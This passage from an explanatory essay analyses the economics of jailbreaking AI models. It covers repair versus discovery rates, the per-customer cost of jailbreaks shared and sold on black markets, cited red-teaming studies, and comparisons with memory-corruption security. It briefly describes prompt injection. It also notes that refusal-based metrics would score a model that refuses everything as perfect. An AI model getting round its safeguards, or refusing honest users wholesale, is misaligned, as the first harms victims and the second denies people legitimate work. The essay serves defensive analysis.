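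Doubling the discovery rate or the repair rate brings the defender equally close to that threshold. Below the threshold, faster repair helps more because doubling the repair rate also halves the length of each successful attack. When the product of the two rates is a quarter of the threshold, the attacker succeeds half the time, and doubling either rate cuts this to 29%. The expected time under attack therefore falls by 71% if the repair rate doubles and by 41% if the discovery rate doubles. Until the product reaches a quarter of the threshold, better discovery also makes the attacker search harder, so a developer that improves its testing might at first see more attempts.

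### Sharing the cost among customers

A testing service spreads the cost of its equipment over many customers. If Scan4You had paid for its 30 antivirus products at an assumed $40 a year each, the licences would have cost $100 a month, or 20 cents for each of 500 customers. Customers shared the scanner but not their malware, so a new customer did not cause anyone else's malware to be detected sooner.

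Customers can share skill in the same way. When an experienced tester chose the combinations for Timm and colleagues, 231 of 500 (46%) were universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 1.8% of random combinations. Someone with that skill could sell jailbreaks to beginners for much less than the beginners would spend searching at random.

But any customer can expose a shared jailbreak, as with a shared stub. Suppose the jailbreak has *k* customers, each with a daily chance *h* of bringing it to the developer's attention, and the developer then takes *R* days to repair it. The jailbreak lasts about 1/(*kh*) + *R* days. Dividing *C* by this lifetime and by the number of customers gives each customer's share:

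cost per customer per day = *C* ÷ (1/*h* + *kR*)

The next table uses the $454 jailbreak and assumes that *h* is 5%.

| Customers | Repair takes 5 days | Repair takes 1 day | Immediate repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18.16 | $21.62 | $22.70 |
| 10 | $6.49 | $15.13 | $22.70 |
| 100 | $0.87 | $3.78 | $22.70 |

If repair takes five days, going from one customer to 100 shortens the jailbreak's life from 25 days to just over five, but each customer pays 95% less per day of access. If repair is immediate, sharing saves nothing, because 100 customers use up jailbreaks 100 times as fast as one. Sharing saves money only because the jailbreak keeps working between discovery and repair, so quick repair particularly hurts services that sell one jailbreak to many people.

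Some costs don't fall as a seller gains customers. Each customer's requests still have to go through an account, and a seller who takes on careless customers raises *h* for the rest. A criminal with many victims can spread costs across them without relying on strangers to be careful, as Levashov did when he paid about six cents per infected computer.

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that updates its defences every 24 hours and buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. A seller who lowered the price to reach more customers would also be selling to the developer. However, regular purchases could encourage sellers to find more jailbreaks.

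### Is AI safety repeating the security arms race?

Williams-King and colleagues compare jailbreaks with memory corruption, in which an attacker's input overwrites part of a program's memory and can run as instructions. Memory errors account for about 70% of reported software flaws, despite decades of work on defences. The only lasting remedies have been proving code correct or using programming languages that prevent such errors. A language model similarly receives its instructions and the user's text together, with no strict boundary between them. They therefore predict that attackers will keep succeeding until developers adopt more principled defences than fine-tuning.

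*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by the Microsoft team that attacks the company's own AI products to find weaknesses, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same history. In prompt injection, text hidden in a document or message takes control of an AI system. The team expects layered defences to make this much less of a problem without eliminating it, as they did with buffer overflows, a common kind of memory corruption.

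Both papers could be right about memory corruption, because one counts flaws and the other considers the cost of attacks. Cost is the better measure for deciding whether evasion pays, since a count gives a flaw that takes experts months to exploit the same weight as one that takes an afternoon. The Microsoft team argues that security should make an attack cost more than it is worth, because no system is completely secure.

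The prediction depends on attacks being cheap, and their cost now varies with the model and the subject. A random search found jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at $58 each, but the same method found none that worked across biology requests on any of the four models, including Grok. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance, and attributes improvements in resistance to engineering work.

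Another premise, that defences are expensive, is only partly true. They take time to build, and Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest ones to more than a year of repeated improvement. But they can take little compute to run, as Anthropic's probe shows, and failed attacks help the developer improve them. *Preventing Jailbreak Prompts as Malicious Tools for Cybercriminals* (Tshimula, Ndona and colleagues, 2024) compares learning from these attempts to using a honeypot, a decoy like the one Symantec set up.

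The missing boundary between instructions and data matters more for prompt injection than for the jailbreaks criminals buy. A boundary could stop an AI assistant from following instructions in a malicious document. But a customer who asks for malware is entitled to give the model instructions, so the boundary would not stop the model from following them.

Williams-King and colleagues also cite image recognition, where some 9,000 papers produced no lasting defence against altered pictures. Attackers in that research generally had access to the model's internals, so the comparison fits open-weight models better than hosted ones. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher quoted in the paper, suggests that this access may have made the problem too hard to solve, but that language models may be even harder to secure.

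Whether a defender wins also depends on what counts as winning. Majumdar and Chavan prove that a defender eventually blocks every attack in a fixed set if it always has some chance of finding each one and its repairs work and last. When longer conversations or new tools keep adding attacks, the defender still blocks each one eventually, but it may never have all of them blocked at once. Developers could therefore fix every jailbreak they learn of while testers continue to break every model. Repairs may also not last, because further fine-tuning can undo earlier safety training.

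### Objections to the comparison

Malware has to run on a victim's computer, where security software may catch it at any time, but a jailbreak only has to produce an answer, which the attacker keeps even after the developer patches the guardrail. If the $454 jailbreak produced 100 useful answers a day for a week, each would cost 65 cents. If the developer patched the guardrail after one day, each would cost $4.54, which is still very little if one answer is worth thousands of dollars.

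If a jailbroken model writes malware, though, the malware still has to get past antivirus software, so the attacker pays for both kinds of evasion. Instructions for a weapon don't have to pass a second check. Developers also can't rely on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse. Timm and colleagues cite new research in which that effect disappears as models become more capable.

The formula is least useful when a request looks innocent. Someone who wants a polite letter for a scam needs about one attempt, and the developer has no bypass to repair. Even experts can find intent hard to judge. When FAR.AI asked specialists to review a sample of its harmful requests, their ratings were mixed for chemistry and explosives, partly because a request that doesn't state its purpose may have a legitimate one. On repairs, the Microsoft team notes that testers can usually reproduce and explain a software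 flaw, but a prompt may produce a harmful answer only some of the time, and for reasons nobody understands.

Cost per day is also the wrong measure for someone who needs to succeed only once. A fraudster who uses a jailbreak every day loses out whenever it stops working, but an attacker planning a single catastrophe compares all of *C* with the value of achieving it. Quick repair helps against that attacker only if the project takes a long time. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak appears, which leaves enough time for a developer that responds within one month. They acknowledge that this kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm.

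A high price may not stop such a person either. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice may have up to $30,000, more than twice the $14,200 that FAR.AI gives as the minimum cost of a universal jailbreak for the best-protected models. For somebody planning a mass killing, the larger deterrent may be *L*, if the developer can identify them and reports them to the police.

Stronger defences also harm honest users. Suppose a developer has a million customers, 100 of them attackers, and a rule for closing accounts that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The rule closes 90 attackers' accounts and about 1,000 honest ones. If new accounts cost $4 each, the attackers can replace theirs for a total of $360.

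FAR.AI's cost estimates don't account for honest users whose requests are refused, so an AI model that refused every request would get a perfect result. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, a defender is sometimes better off leaving attacks profitable, because deterring them would cost more than the harm they do. The defender's costs in their model include only testing and repair. If they also included the loss from turning away honest customers, full deterrence would be worthwhile less often.
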